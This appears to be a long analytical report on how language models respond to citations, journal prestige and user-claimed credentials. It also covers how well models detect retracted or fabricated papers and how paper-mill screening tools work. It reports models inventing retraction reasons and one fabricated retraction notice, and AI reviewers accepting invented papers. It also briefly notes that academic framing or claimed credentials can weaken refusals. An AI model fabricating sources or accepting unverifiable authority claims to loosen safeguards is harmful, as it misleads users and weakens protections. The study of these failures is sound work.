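| True claim | According to Brandvold et al. (2016) in *Nature*, the answer to "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?" is carbon dioxide. | According to Jumper et al. (2021) in *Nature*, the answer to "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?" is carbon dioxide. |
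| False claim | According to Brandvold et al. (2016) in *Nature*, the answer to "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?" is nitrogen. | According to Jumper et al. (2021) in *Nature*, the answer to "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?" is nitrogen. |

"Real" here means only that the publication exists. The paper by Jumper and colleagues is about predicting the shapes of proteins, and about half of the benchmark's citations come from a different field than the claim. Each citation gives only an author, a journal or other venue, and a year, which is rarely enough to tell from memory whether a paper exists, so the models probably couldn't distinguish most real citations from fabricated ones. Real citations increased errors by a similar amount. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate on true claims rose by 19.6 points with a fabricated citation and by 15.6 with a real one.

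The next table compares each model's errors with its errors on the same kind of claim without a citation.

| Model | Error rate on true claims with a fabricated citation | Change from no citation (points) | Errors on false claims with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 | Fell |
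| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 | No clear change |

Khurana and colleagues write that true claims with fabricated citations produced the most errors in every model, but this is not true of two models in their own data. Without a citation, Gemma 3 4B got 42.2% of false claims wrong and DeepSeek V3.2 got 19.4% wrong, both higher than their rates in the table. None of the seven models tested is a current flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the team leaves larger models for future work.

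### Deference or disbelief

The citation in each prompt supports the claim, so a model that deferred to citations would accept more claims, making fewer errors on true ones and more on false ones. Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones. Their errors on false claims fell by between 6.5 points (Claude) and 13.9 points (Llama). Khurana and colleagues suggest that the citation may have prompted closer scrutiny, but that should also have reduced errors on true claims. A model that became more likely to reject any claim, true or false, would show both changes.

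A standard calculation from psychology separates how well a judge can tell true from false from how readily the judge says "true". Let *H* be the share of true claims a model accepts and *F* the share of false claims it accepts. Its ability to tell them apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. If we assume that every error was a wrong verdict on the claim, Claude accepted 67.9% of true claims and 17.0% of false ones without a citation. With a fabricated citation, it accepted 52.9% and 10.5%. Its *d′* barely moved, from 1.42 to 1.33, so most of the change was a greater reluctance to say "true". For Llama, *d′* fell from just over 1 to about 0.8, which means that it also became somewhat worse at telling true from false.

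The citation seems to have made the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini less accurate in general, perhaps by distracting them. Their errors on false claims rose by up to 4.6 points, which fits deference rather than disbelief, but their errors on true claims rose as well.

Whether extra disbelief does harm depends on how many of the cited claims are false. AuthorityBench has equal numbers of true and false claims, and adding a fabricated citation raised Claude's overall error rate by about 4 percentage points. If more than 70% of the claims had been false, the same extra disbelief would have made Claude more accurate. Most claims that people cite papers for are presumably true, so in ordinary use the extra disbelief probably makes Claude less accurate.

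### The judge and the mismatched citations

Some of the "errors" in AuthorityBench may be responses that only doubted the source. It would be sensible for a model to reply that it couldn't confirm the Brandvold paper, but the benchmark has only two labels, hallucination and no hallucination. A small model, Qwen3-8B, assigned them. It was told whether the claim was true and given details of the source, but it couldn't look anything up. Two researchers also labelled 1,500 responses by hand and agreed with each other 90.7% of the time. That is good agreement on a yes-or-no question, but it doesn't show how often models denied the claim and how often they only doubted the source.

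The most striking error rates were for true general-knowledge claims with fabricated citations, at 77.9% for Llama, 77.4% for Claude and 68.9% for GPT 5.4 mini. These claims come from a Wikipedia-based dataset that has no academic citations, so Khurana and colleagues made the "real" citations by borrowing authors, venues and years from the science, law and medicine sets. A true statement about a pop group could end up with a citation to a medical paper. Both the "real" and the fabricated citations are false attributions, so this part of the benchmark can't show whether it matters that a cited paper exists.

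A citation from a different field than the claim can also give a model a good reason for doubt. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with a legal citation and on 35.7% with a citation from another field. But Claude's results hardly depended on whether the fields matched, so mismatched citations can't explain its shift towards disbelief.

FalseCite, the forerunner of AuthorityBench, can't be used to detect such a shift because it contains only false claims. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, collected 82,000 false claims and tested GPT-4o-mini, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B. Adding a random fabricated citation raised GPT-4o-mini's error rate from 24% to 64%, while a citation that suited the topic raised it to 61%. Random citations also increased errors more in the other two models.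 This is surprising if models are deferring to sources, since a suitable source should be more convincing.

The judge used by Mao and colleagues, GPT-4.1, may be responsible. It had been right 75.2% of the time on an existing test of hallucinated answers. They told it to assess the claim and not the citation when it couldn't verify the source, but it still marked responses as hallucinated when the citation was implausible, and random citations are more often implausible. GPT 5.4 mini, a newer model from the same company as GPT-4o-mini, made fewer errors on false claims with fabricated citations. It may have learned to be more suspicious, but the two studies also used different prompts and judges, which could explain the difference.

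### Why journal prestige made no difference

Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 journals and other venues into four tiers of prestige. When prompts included fabricated citations, the models' error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers, and no model's errors rose or fell steadily with prestige. An invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. The apparent nationality of the author's surname also made little difference.

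This seems to conflict with the studies by Zhu and by Schuster, in which models put more trust in documents from authoritative institutions. But those models had to judge claims they couldn't have known from training. Many of AuthorityBench's claims come from exam questions and Wikipedia, so a model can often rely on what it already knows, and a journal's name makes less difference.

The signals also differed in size. Zhu's team changed everything that identified a document's publisher, while AuthorityBench changes a few words in one sentence. Even its lowest tier consists largely of real journals, whereas Schuster's sources ranged from government agencies to social media accounts. A model's response might depend heavily on whether a claim comes from a journal or a stranger's post, but hardly at all on which journal it comes from. Researchers could test this by attaching AuthorityBench's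 citations to claims about invented subjects and including some unranked sources, such as blogs.

The wording of the citation mattered more than the journal, with gaps of 4 to 17 points between formats. Citations that opened with "According to" and the source were among the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models, while those that gave only a surname and a year were the least harmful in six models.

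### Claims about the user

Luo and colleagues also note a report that academic framing can weaken models' refusals of harmful requests.

Users can also claim authority for themselves, for example by writing "I am a researcher at the University of Gothenburg". A model can't check this from the text, because an impostor can type the same words as a genuine researcher. Adding a job title, a lab and a grant number doesn't help much, since universities publish these details. An assistant with web search could confirm that the researcher exists, but not that the user is that researcher.

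The content of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose either, because someone developing a treatment may ask the same questions as someone planning to cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 it refined the filter, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic admits that professional biologists therefore can't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

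### Checking the person instead

AI companies have responded with access programmes that check the person or organisation outside the conversation and loosen the safeguards on approved accounts. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, for example, the company's two newest models in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos.

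Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers for security professionals. Applicants confirm their identity, describe their work and attest to their security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It normally requires approved users to let it retain their data to look for misuse. Individuals need a paid plan and can get only the lowest tier, Defense Access. For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government.

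OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. An approved account is a valuable credential, and the key makes it harder to steal or share because nobody can copy the login stored on it.

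Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which doesn't loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Loosening them requires Daybreak Red, which is for organisations.

These checks fit Spence's theory of signals better than a sentence in a prompt does. A security key is no harder for an impostor to use than for a genuine researcher. An identity check is harder or riskier for the impostor, who must either forge documents or give a real name that investigators could later trace.

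### Errors and critics

Verifying a person's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* described people who had concealed their location and the purpose of their work. Some of the requests came through a platform whose users include virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Many of those virologists could presumably prove their credentials, but that would not have shown Anthropic what the work was for.

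The checks also cause trouble for legitimate users. OpenAI apologised for a technical fault in its verification process, after which it removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Daybreak isn't available in every region, support staff can't override a failed verification, and users who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose their accounts permanently. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

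A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved under their own name that afternoon. The same article quotes a TechCrunch headline about OpenAI restricting one of its own cybersecurity models after criticising Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos.

### Researchers without an institution

Independent researchers have fewer options, especially in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf and a research purpose that fits its mission. The organisation must also cover certain legal costs if somebody misuses the access. A retired biologist working alone has no institution to meet these conditions.

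OpenAI's specialised biology models are no easier to get. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, they are open to approved organisations with business agreements and to labs at US universities. A university email address isn't enough, because approval for one lab doesn't extend to other labs. Anthropic's life sciences programme is meant for vetted individuals as well as organisations, but in September 2026 Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic lets any researcher apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but the credits only pay for usage.

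Affiliation and publications also determine who gets free or discounted access. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is open to faculty and postdocs at eligible institutions who have published relevant research in the past three years. According to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants there sign in with a university email address and confirm their affiliation through the verification service SheerID. This catches people who invent a university post, but paper mills sell publications mostly to people who have real posts. Such a customer could meet both requirements, while an independent researcher with a long record of sound work would fail the affiliation requirement.

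## Can a language model recognise a fake or retracted paper by itself?

A paper-mill customer can pass an affiliation check because nobody reads the papers. A language model could read them, and it might catch a bad one by recalling that the journal had retracted it, detecting from the text that the results are made up, or recognising that the journal is fake. In tests, models without web access recalled fewer than one in five prominent retractions, and AI reviewers given only the text did little better than chance at identifying fabricated papers. How well models recognise fake journals is less clear.

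### Remembering a retraction

Thelwall chose the 161 retracted articles to give the models a good chance of recognising the retractions. All had attracted wide attention online, and journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Even so, GPT OSS 120B recognised only 29 (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19 (12%).

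All three models recognised the same 14 articles, whereas independent guesses at these rates would have agreed on fewer than one. So the models weren't guessing, and they evidently do retain some information about some retractions. But all three missed 125 of the articles, so pooling their answers would have caught only 36 (22%).

The models usually gave the wrong reasons, even for retractions they recognised. Gemma attributed the withdrawal of a paper on superconductivity partly to fabricated data. According to the journal's notice, the paper instead misdescribed the origin of its materials, its measurements and its data processing. The models may have learned that a paper was in trouble without learning why, and made up a plausible reason, much as they make up the details of a reference.

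Thelwall also gave the models 34,070 articles from eight journals published by MDPI, nearly all of them unretracted. The models made 28 false claims of retraction and 48,803 correct denials when given titles and abstracts. They made 55 false claims and 48,977 correct denials when given full texts, but nearly half of the replies to full texts were missing or unusable. One false claim included a complete retraction notice that named the wrong journal and described plagiarism that never happened.

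A "yes" from such a model is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose journals have retracted one in 1,000 of the papers people ask about, and a model recognises 15% of those and wrongly flags 0.06% of the rest. Out of a million papers, it would flag 150 retracted ones and about 600 others. A flagged paper would have a one-in-five chance of being retracted, while a "no" would only lower the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 0.85 in 1,000. On these figures, a flagged paper would be worth looking up, although Thelwall considers it safe to ignore a model's claim that a paper has been retracted. The model would probably recognise fewer than 15% of obscure retracted papers, which would make its flags on obscure papers less reliable.

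The low scores may be partly due to the models searching the text for a retraction statement instead of drawing on what they had learned in training. When a model wrongly answered that an article had not been retracted, its explanation often cited the lack of such a statement in the title and abstract. Three of the MDPI articles turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models got eight of nine answers right when they had the full text. The prompt may have encouraged the models to rely on the text, since it instructed them to answer from the title and abstract. They might have done better if it had asked what they had learned about the article.

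A model that relies on a retraction label will miss any copy that lacks one. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes an example from SciSpace, one of the research tools that Labenbacher's team tested. SciSpace offered a PDF of a retracted article that appeared to be the original version, with no watermark or notice. When asked whether the article had been retracted, its chat function replied that this was "not discussed in the paper".

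An earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model would raise such problems without being asked. GPT-4o-mini rated the quality of 217 prominent articles from their titles and abstracts, 30 times each, on the four-star scale that the UK uses to assess its universities' research. Most of the articles had been retracted, and the others had been corrected or called into question. None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, and 73% of the articles averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

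Because of an error in the data, two other entries had a retraction notice instead of an abstract. They averaged only 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model may have responded to the word "retracted" in the text, but a retraction notice also contains no research that could justify a high rating.

Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the same model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. The model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil of this species is a forgery and the article was retracted in 2012. The five claims that it cast doubt on every time were all about health, three of them about COVID-19, perhaps because its training data included many rebuttals of those claims. Endorsing a claim from a retracted article isn't always a mistake, since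 other studies may support it.

### Assistants that can search

An assistant with web access can look up whether a paper has been retracted instead of having to remember it. Labenbacher and colleagues asked each of nine tools for an overview of a retracted paper's topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and for how many of the 75 questions its result changed when the researchers asked again.

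| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Results that changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 19 |

The three tools built for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them depend on their own databases, which aren't regularly synchronised with sources such as PubMed. A single wrong answer made the whole set count as wrong, and calling a retracted paper "heavily criticized" didn't count as correct, so a tool that scored zero may still have recognised some retractions.

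A list of references is harder to check than a single paper. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* (2025) describes a test of 21 chatbots by Konradin Metze and colleagues. They compiled 132 references: 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of the namesakes' papers. The chatbots seem to have judged papers partly by their author's reputation, a credibility signal that in this case counted against sound work.

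Three months later, Metze's team repeated the test with seven of the chatbots. This time, some answers included hedges, such as that a paper was "worth double-checking". Metze considers such answers useless in practice because the point of asking was to avoid checking every reference by hand.

Both tests date from 2025, and a current assistant should easily be able to look up a paper's status if a user asks. But someone who just wants a trustworthy source, as in the TIGIT example, may not think to ask.

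### Judging the text

If a fabricated paper hasn't been retracted, there is no notice to find, and a model has to judge the paper by its contents. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers could do this. GPT-5 wrote complete papers on topics in AI research without running any experiments, inventing the results and drawing figures from them. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored each paper as conference reviewers would. They saw only the paper and couldn't search the literature or run code.

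The panel accepted a paper if its average score was at least 7. Jiang's team chose this cutoff so that the panel would accept real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, about as often as the conference did (32%). The panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how they presented their invented results. It accepted papers that claimed extraordinary improvements most often. With a slightly lower cutoff, it accepted between 49% and 82%.

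So the panel was at least as favourable to the fabrications as to real submissions, possibly because the same company made the writer and all three reviewers, which may favour similar scientific prose. The experiment didn't include reviewers from other developers.

Some reviews raised doubts about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. Depending on the type of paper, o3 raised such doubts in 26% to 51% of its reviews, and 26% to 52% of those reviews still gave an accepting score. For o4-mini, the share with an accepting score was between 50% and 100%, but it raised so few doubts that these percentages are based on a handful of papers. An editor who sorted submissions by score would miss many of the warnings.

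The team also tested detection directly on 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. In one version the models checked for fabricated or unsupported material while writing a review, and in the other they did only the check.

| Model | Task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and detection | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3 | Detection only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
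| o4-mini | Review and detection | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Detection only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and detection | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Detection only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

The best accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. At a realistic base rate (the share of fakes among all the documents being screened), most of the papers flagged would still be real. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers are fabricated, in line with Adam Day's upper estimate for paper mills. At the rates in the table's first row, o3 would flag 16 of them along with 440 real papers, so about 96% of the papers it flagged would be real.

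However, the 84% in the second row may overstate o3's mistakes. The models had to flag empirically unsupported material as well as fabrication, and ICLR rejects about two thirds of its submissions, so some of the real papers probably made claims that their evidence didn't support. Flagging those papers isn't a mistake, but it means that a flag can't be taken as a sign of fraud.

Adding the detection task to the review raised the share of papers with at least one integrity warning from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share that the panel accepted from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues don't say how much of the increase in acceptances came from real papers, so the reviewers didn't necessarily become more lenient towards fakes.

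The three reviewer models date from spring 2025, and newer models would probably find more contradictions and implausible numbers. But a careful forger can invent fully consistent data, and even an expert who reads only the paper would then find no sign of forgery. The five checkers in Zhu's study could at least search the web.

### "Clear errors" in almost every paper

Thelwall wondered whether the models had falsely claimed retractions because they had found serious mistakes. He asked the same three models whether the full texts from the MDPI journals contained clear errors in their research methods, and told them not to mention errors they were unsure about. Among the usable answers, Gemma reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal. Depending on the journal, GPT OSS reported them in 58% to 95% of articles and DeepSeek in 58% to 86%.

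Thelwall looked at some of these claims in 30 articles. Some were wrong, and others were right but trivial, such as one about a missing decimal point. Only two seemed both plausible and serious, and they were too complex for him to be sure.

A warning helps only if it appears more often on bad papers than on good ones. Suppose a model checks the same 1,000 papers, including 20 fakes, and flags every fake and 97% of the rest. It would flag 971 papers, of which 2.1% would be fake, compared with 2.0% of the original 1,000. The model could truthfully be advertised as catching every fake, but so could a system that marked every paper "suspicious".

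The answers also depended more on the model than on the journal. In *Humanities*, for example, Gemma reported clear errors in 97% of articles and GPT OSS in 58%. If both were measuring the same property of the papers, their rates should be much closer.

### Recognising a fake journal

None of these experiments asked a model whether a journal was questionable or hijacked, so they don't show how accurately models can tell. Good recall of famous journals wouldn't be enough to spot a hijacked one, because everything a model has learned about the title may be favourable and true of the real journal. The fake may differ only in its web address or publisher's details, which a pasted reference often leaves out.

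A model also can't know from its training about a hijacking that happened afterwards. In Thelwall's retraction test, when the models explained a retraction in detail, they often named the wrong journal and almost always gave the wrong volume.

A fair test would need to include small legitimate journals along with fake ones. A model that called every unfamiliar title predatory would catch many questionable journals, but it would also mislabel legitimate ones that publish in local languages or serve a small field.

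### How human readers compare

Human readers also struggle to spot false claims from the text alone. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* with 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each read four abstracts written by GPT-5, half of which made false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians would have acted on 31 of the 40 true abstracts they rated (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%).

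A physician's willingness to act therefore raised the odds that an abstract was true by only about a third (a factor of 1.35). With so few ratings, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, so the physicians may have been unable to tell true abstracts from false ones. They gave both kinds similar scores for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. The abstracts they would have acted on scored higher for accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar.

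These physicians can't fairly be ranked against o3, whose flags during review raised the odds that a paper was fabricated by a factor of 1.8. The physicians read abstracts, while o3 read whole papers and was told to look for fabrication. Some of the physicians might have become suspicious if told that half of the abstracts were false. They were also saying what they would do in a survey rather than making treatment decisions, and a doctor at work could look for the full study or ask a colleague.

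Other studies have tested whether people can tell AI-written abstracts from human-written ones. In *Confidence without consensus?* (2026), clinicians judging urology abstracts recognised 49% of the AI-written ones, but only 40% of those written by Claude. They also mistook 38% of the human-written abstracts for AI. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (2023), eight experts were right 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the abstract's format. Improvements in AI writing since then may explain some of the difference, but the studies also covered different fields and used different methods. By early 2024, *Human-Written vs AI-Generated Texts in Orthopedic Academic Literature* had found that neither researchers nor detection software could identify AI-written versions of five abstracts.

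Even perfect scores on these tests wouldn't show that readers can recognise fraud. GPT-5 generated both the true and the false abstracts in the German trial, and an honest researcher may use the same model to describe real patients.

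## How do investigators detect fabricated text and data?

The physicians in the German trial could judge each abstract only by their impression of it. Investigators look for traces that a particular method of forgery leaves, such as odd vocabulary, impossible averages or a reused photograph. These checks can work well, but each stops working when forgers change how they produce papers.

### Tortured phrases

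A paper mill that copies a published paper has to get past plagiarism software, which looks for strings of words that match earlier publications. Paraphrasing software breaks up those strings by replacing words with synonyms, but it also replaces words in technical terms, which have no synonyms. The results are called tortured phrases. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, lists "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise", "invulnerable framework" for "immune system" and "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest", a machine-learning method. Besançon argues that these mistakes don't come from people writing in a second language, because they usually know the standard terms of their field.

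The Problematic Paper Screener, built by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, automatically searches publications for tortured phrases. Its core is a list that pairs each phrase with the term it probably replaced. Every week the software checks about 130 million publications against the list, according to Cabanac's *Problematic Paper Screener*, and posts the matches on a public website. Volunteers then read the papers, confirm or reject the matches, and report bad papers on PubPeer. They also suggest new phrases. The list had 276 entries when Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022) described the system in *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*. It has since grown to more than 7,000, according to Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*.

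The human check matters because a legitimate paper can contain a tortured phrase. Besançon expects the screener to flag his own essay because it quotes many such phrases. Requiring at least two tortured phrases in a paper removes most false matches. CNRS News reports that at least 98% of the papers flagged under this rule were plagiarized. The rule flagged 416 articles from 2018, 638 from 2019, 1,135 from 2020 and more than 1,500 of the nearly 6 million from 2021.

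Those counts are now too low because the list has since grown. In 2025, Besançon found 6,583 papers with tortured phrases published by the engineering association IEEE. He had reported a few hundred of them on PubPeer, and most were still in print. Other publishers have acted. By early 2025 the screener had contributed to more than 1,000 retractions, and in October 2026 IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers. One described "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably smart grids and smart homes, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026).

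The screener can match only phrases that somebody has already noticed. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) tested a way to find new ones with a language model, which estimates how likely each word is in its context. The method flagged terms made of very unlikely words. It found 87% of the tortured phrases in the test, but 39% of the terms it flagged were legitimate expressions, so experts still had to check them.

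### Why language models remove this trace

Older paraphrasing software swaps words with little regard for context. A language model chooses words that are likely to appear together, and in a machine-learning paper the most likely word after "random" is often "forest". So when a paper mill asks a model to rewrite a stolen paragraph, the model tends to keep the technical terms and change the sentences around them. The new version shares few long strings with the original and contains no tortured phrases, and can therefore pass both checks.

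A language model can still produce tortured phrases on request, but a forger has no reason to ask for them. When Besançon told one to replace every word of his abstract with a synonym, it turned "visualization concepts" into "depiction notions". Tortured phrases remain strong evidence against the papers that contain them, but their absence from a recent paper is very weak evidence that the paper is genuine.

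The screener also looks for text that a chatbot left behind, such as "regenerate response", the label of a button in an early version of ChatGPT. Authors can easily evade this check by proofreading their manuscript and deleting such text.

### A classifier for cancer papers

A classifier can detect patterns that nobody has listed. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues suspected that paper mills write titles and abstracts from templates and change only details such as the gene or the type of cancer. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (The BMJ, 2026), they trained a model on 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database labels as paper-mill products, with 2,202 papers they presumed to be genuine as controls.

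They used BERT, a language model much smaller than the ones behind today's assistants, and gave it only titles and abstracts, which are free to read even when the full paper is not. It turns a paper into a score in four steps:

1. The software splits the title and abstract into sentences.
2. BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning.
3. A final layer converts those numbers into a probability that the sentence comes from a paper-mill paper.
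4. The software averages the probabilities and flags the paper if the average exceeds a cutoff.

Suppose five sentences receive probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.60. The average is 0.74, so a cutoff of 0.7 would flag the paper. (These numbers are invented. The team set its cutoff to keep false alarms low.)

The probabilities come from training. Every sentence in a mill paper was labeled "paper mill", even the harmless ones, and training adjusted the model's internal numbers so that its predictions fit the labels better. A sentence that is equally common in both groups should score near 0.5, while one that appears mostly in mill papers should score close to 1. Nobody specified which features the model should use, and Scancar and colleagues can't determine which ones it used.

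The team trained the model on 70% of the papers, tuned it on 17.5%, and tested it on the rest. A larger test used papers that image specialists had linked to paper mills, along with new controls. *Sensitivity* is the share of mill papers that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of controls that it does not flag.

| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch papers and controls | 87% (239 of 276) | 96% (263 of 275) | 91% |
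| Image specialists' papers and controls | 87% (2,698 of 3,094) | 99% (3,073 of 3,100) | 93% |

Queensland University of Technology, which led the work, announced that the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time" (QUT (2026)). But 91% is the model's accuracy on mill papers and controls combined, and it caught 87% of the mill papers.

The second test is encouraging because the specialists had found manipulated images, which the model had no access to. The team also ran the model on 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found unverifiable cell lines or wrong genetic sequences, and it flagged 72% of them. Honest researchers make such errors too, so nobody knows what percentage the model should have flagged.

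Scancar and colleagues then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and the model flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In 2022 it exceeded 10% even among the top tenth of journals by impact factor. Papers on gastric cancer had the highest rate of any cancer type, at 22%.

The flagged papers resemble known mill products but have not been proven fake. Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the flags would be wrong if one in ten cancer papers came from a mill. The number of flagged papers fell slightly after 2022. They suggest that publishers may be acting against mills, PubMed may not yet list all recent papers, or mills may have switched to new templates with the help of AI. If mills have changed their templates, the model is now missing more of their papers.

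### Does the classifier penalise Chinese authors?

Most of the retracted papers in the training data came from Chinese institutions. A model trained on them could learn to recognise how Chinese researchers write English, or which topics they study, instead of fraud. The model flagged 36% of the cancer papers from China, 20% of those from Iran and 2% of those from the United States.

The choice of controls makes this problem harder to rule out. The team took a third of the controls from Sweden, Finland and Norway, where Retraction Watch had recorded no paper-mill retractions, and another third from four prestigious journals, including *Cell*, to avoid including undetected fakes. They added 101 papers from Chinese institutions in the same journals and 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan, where most researchers also speak Mandarin, so that the model wouldn't treat Chinese authorship as a sign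 of fraud. Few of the control authors would have been native English speakers, so the model can't simply have learned to flag non-native English. But an article in *Cell* differs from an ordinary honest paper in many ways, such as topic, ambition and amount of editing.

Scancar and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses but say the tests show no sign of systematic bias. The model wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls, and 90% of the mill papers it missed had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. They argue that a model biased against Chinese authors would wrongly flag their legitimate papers rather than miss their mill papers.

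This reply is weaker than it looks. Half of the test papers were mill papers, and the controls came mainly from Nordic institutions and the four prestigious journals. If few of the controls were Chinese, about 90% of the mill papers must have been Chinese. In that case, a model that missed mill papers from every country at the same rate would also produce a figure of about 90%. The low number of false alarms is also weak evidence, because the tests included hardly any ordinary, honest Chinese papers for the model to flag. The researchers themselves suggest the right remedy, verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand.

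Adam Day, whose company sells a competing kind of screening, raised the problem of false alarms when the team used the same model in a later study of 20 cancer journals. According to *China Science Daily*, Adrian Barnett, a statistician on the team, replied that some of the 4,085 papers flagged in that study may be genuine, but that the sample is too large for this to change the overall trends. A large sample reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the model consistently mistakes one kind of honest paper for a fake.

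The labels are also uncertain, because Retraction Watch's staff assign the "paper mill" tag by interpreting retraction notices, and publishers investigate and describe fraud in different ways.

Three journals are testing the model on new submissions. Editors look more closely at flagged manuscripts but never reject one because of the flag alone. They don't tell authors about flags, and the team hasn't released the model, so that paper mills can't use it to test their templates. This secrecy may keep the model useful for longer, but it prevents outsiders from checking the model for bias against Chinese authors.

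### Differences in writing style

Vague writing might also be a sign of fraud. A 2016 study of about 250 fraudulent papers and as many genuine ones found that the fraudulent ones were more "obfuscated": they used more jargon, abstract language and causal terms, used fewer positive words, and were harder to read. Markowitz, one of the study's two researchers, repeated it with more papers in *Retractions Revisited* (2026).

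Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, sorted 16,663 retraction notices by whether they described fraud, and a third model settled the 297 disagreements. Markowitz obtained full texts for 800 of the fraudulent papers and paired each with an unretracted paper from the same journal and year, nearly always on a similar topic. A word-counting program then measured the five features, and Markowitz combined them into one obfuscation score.

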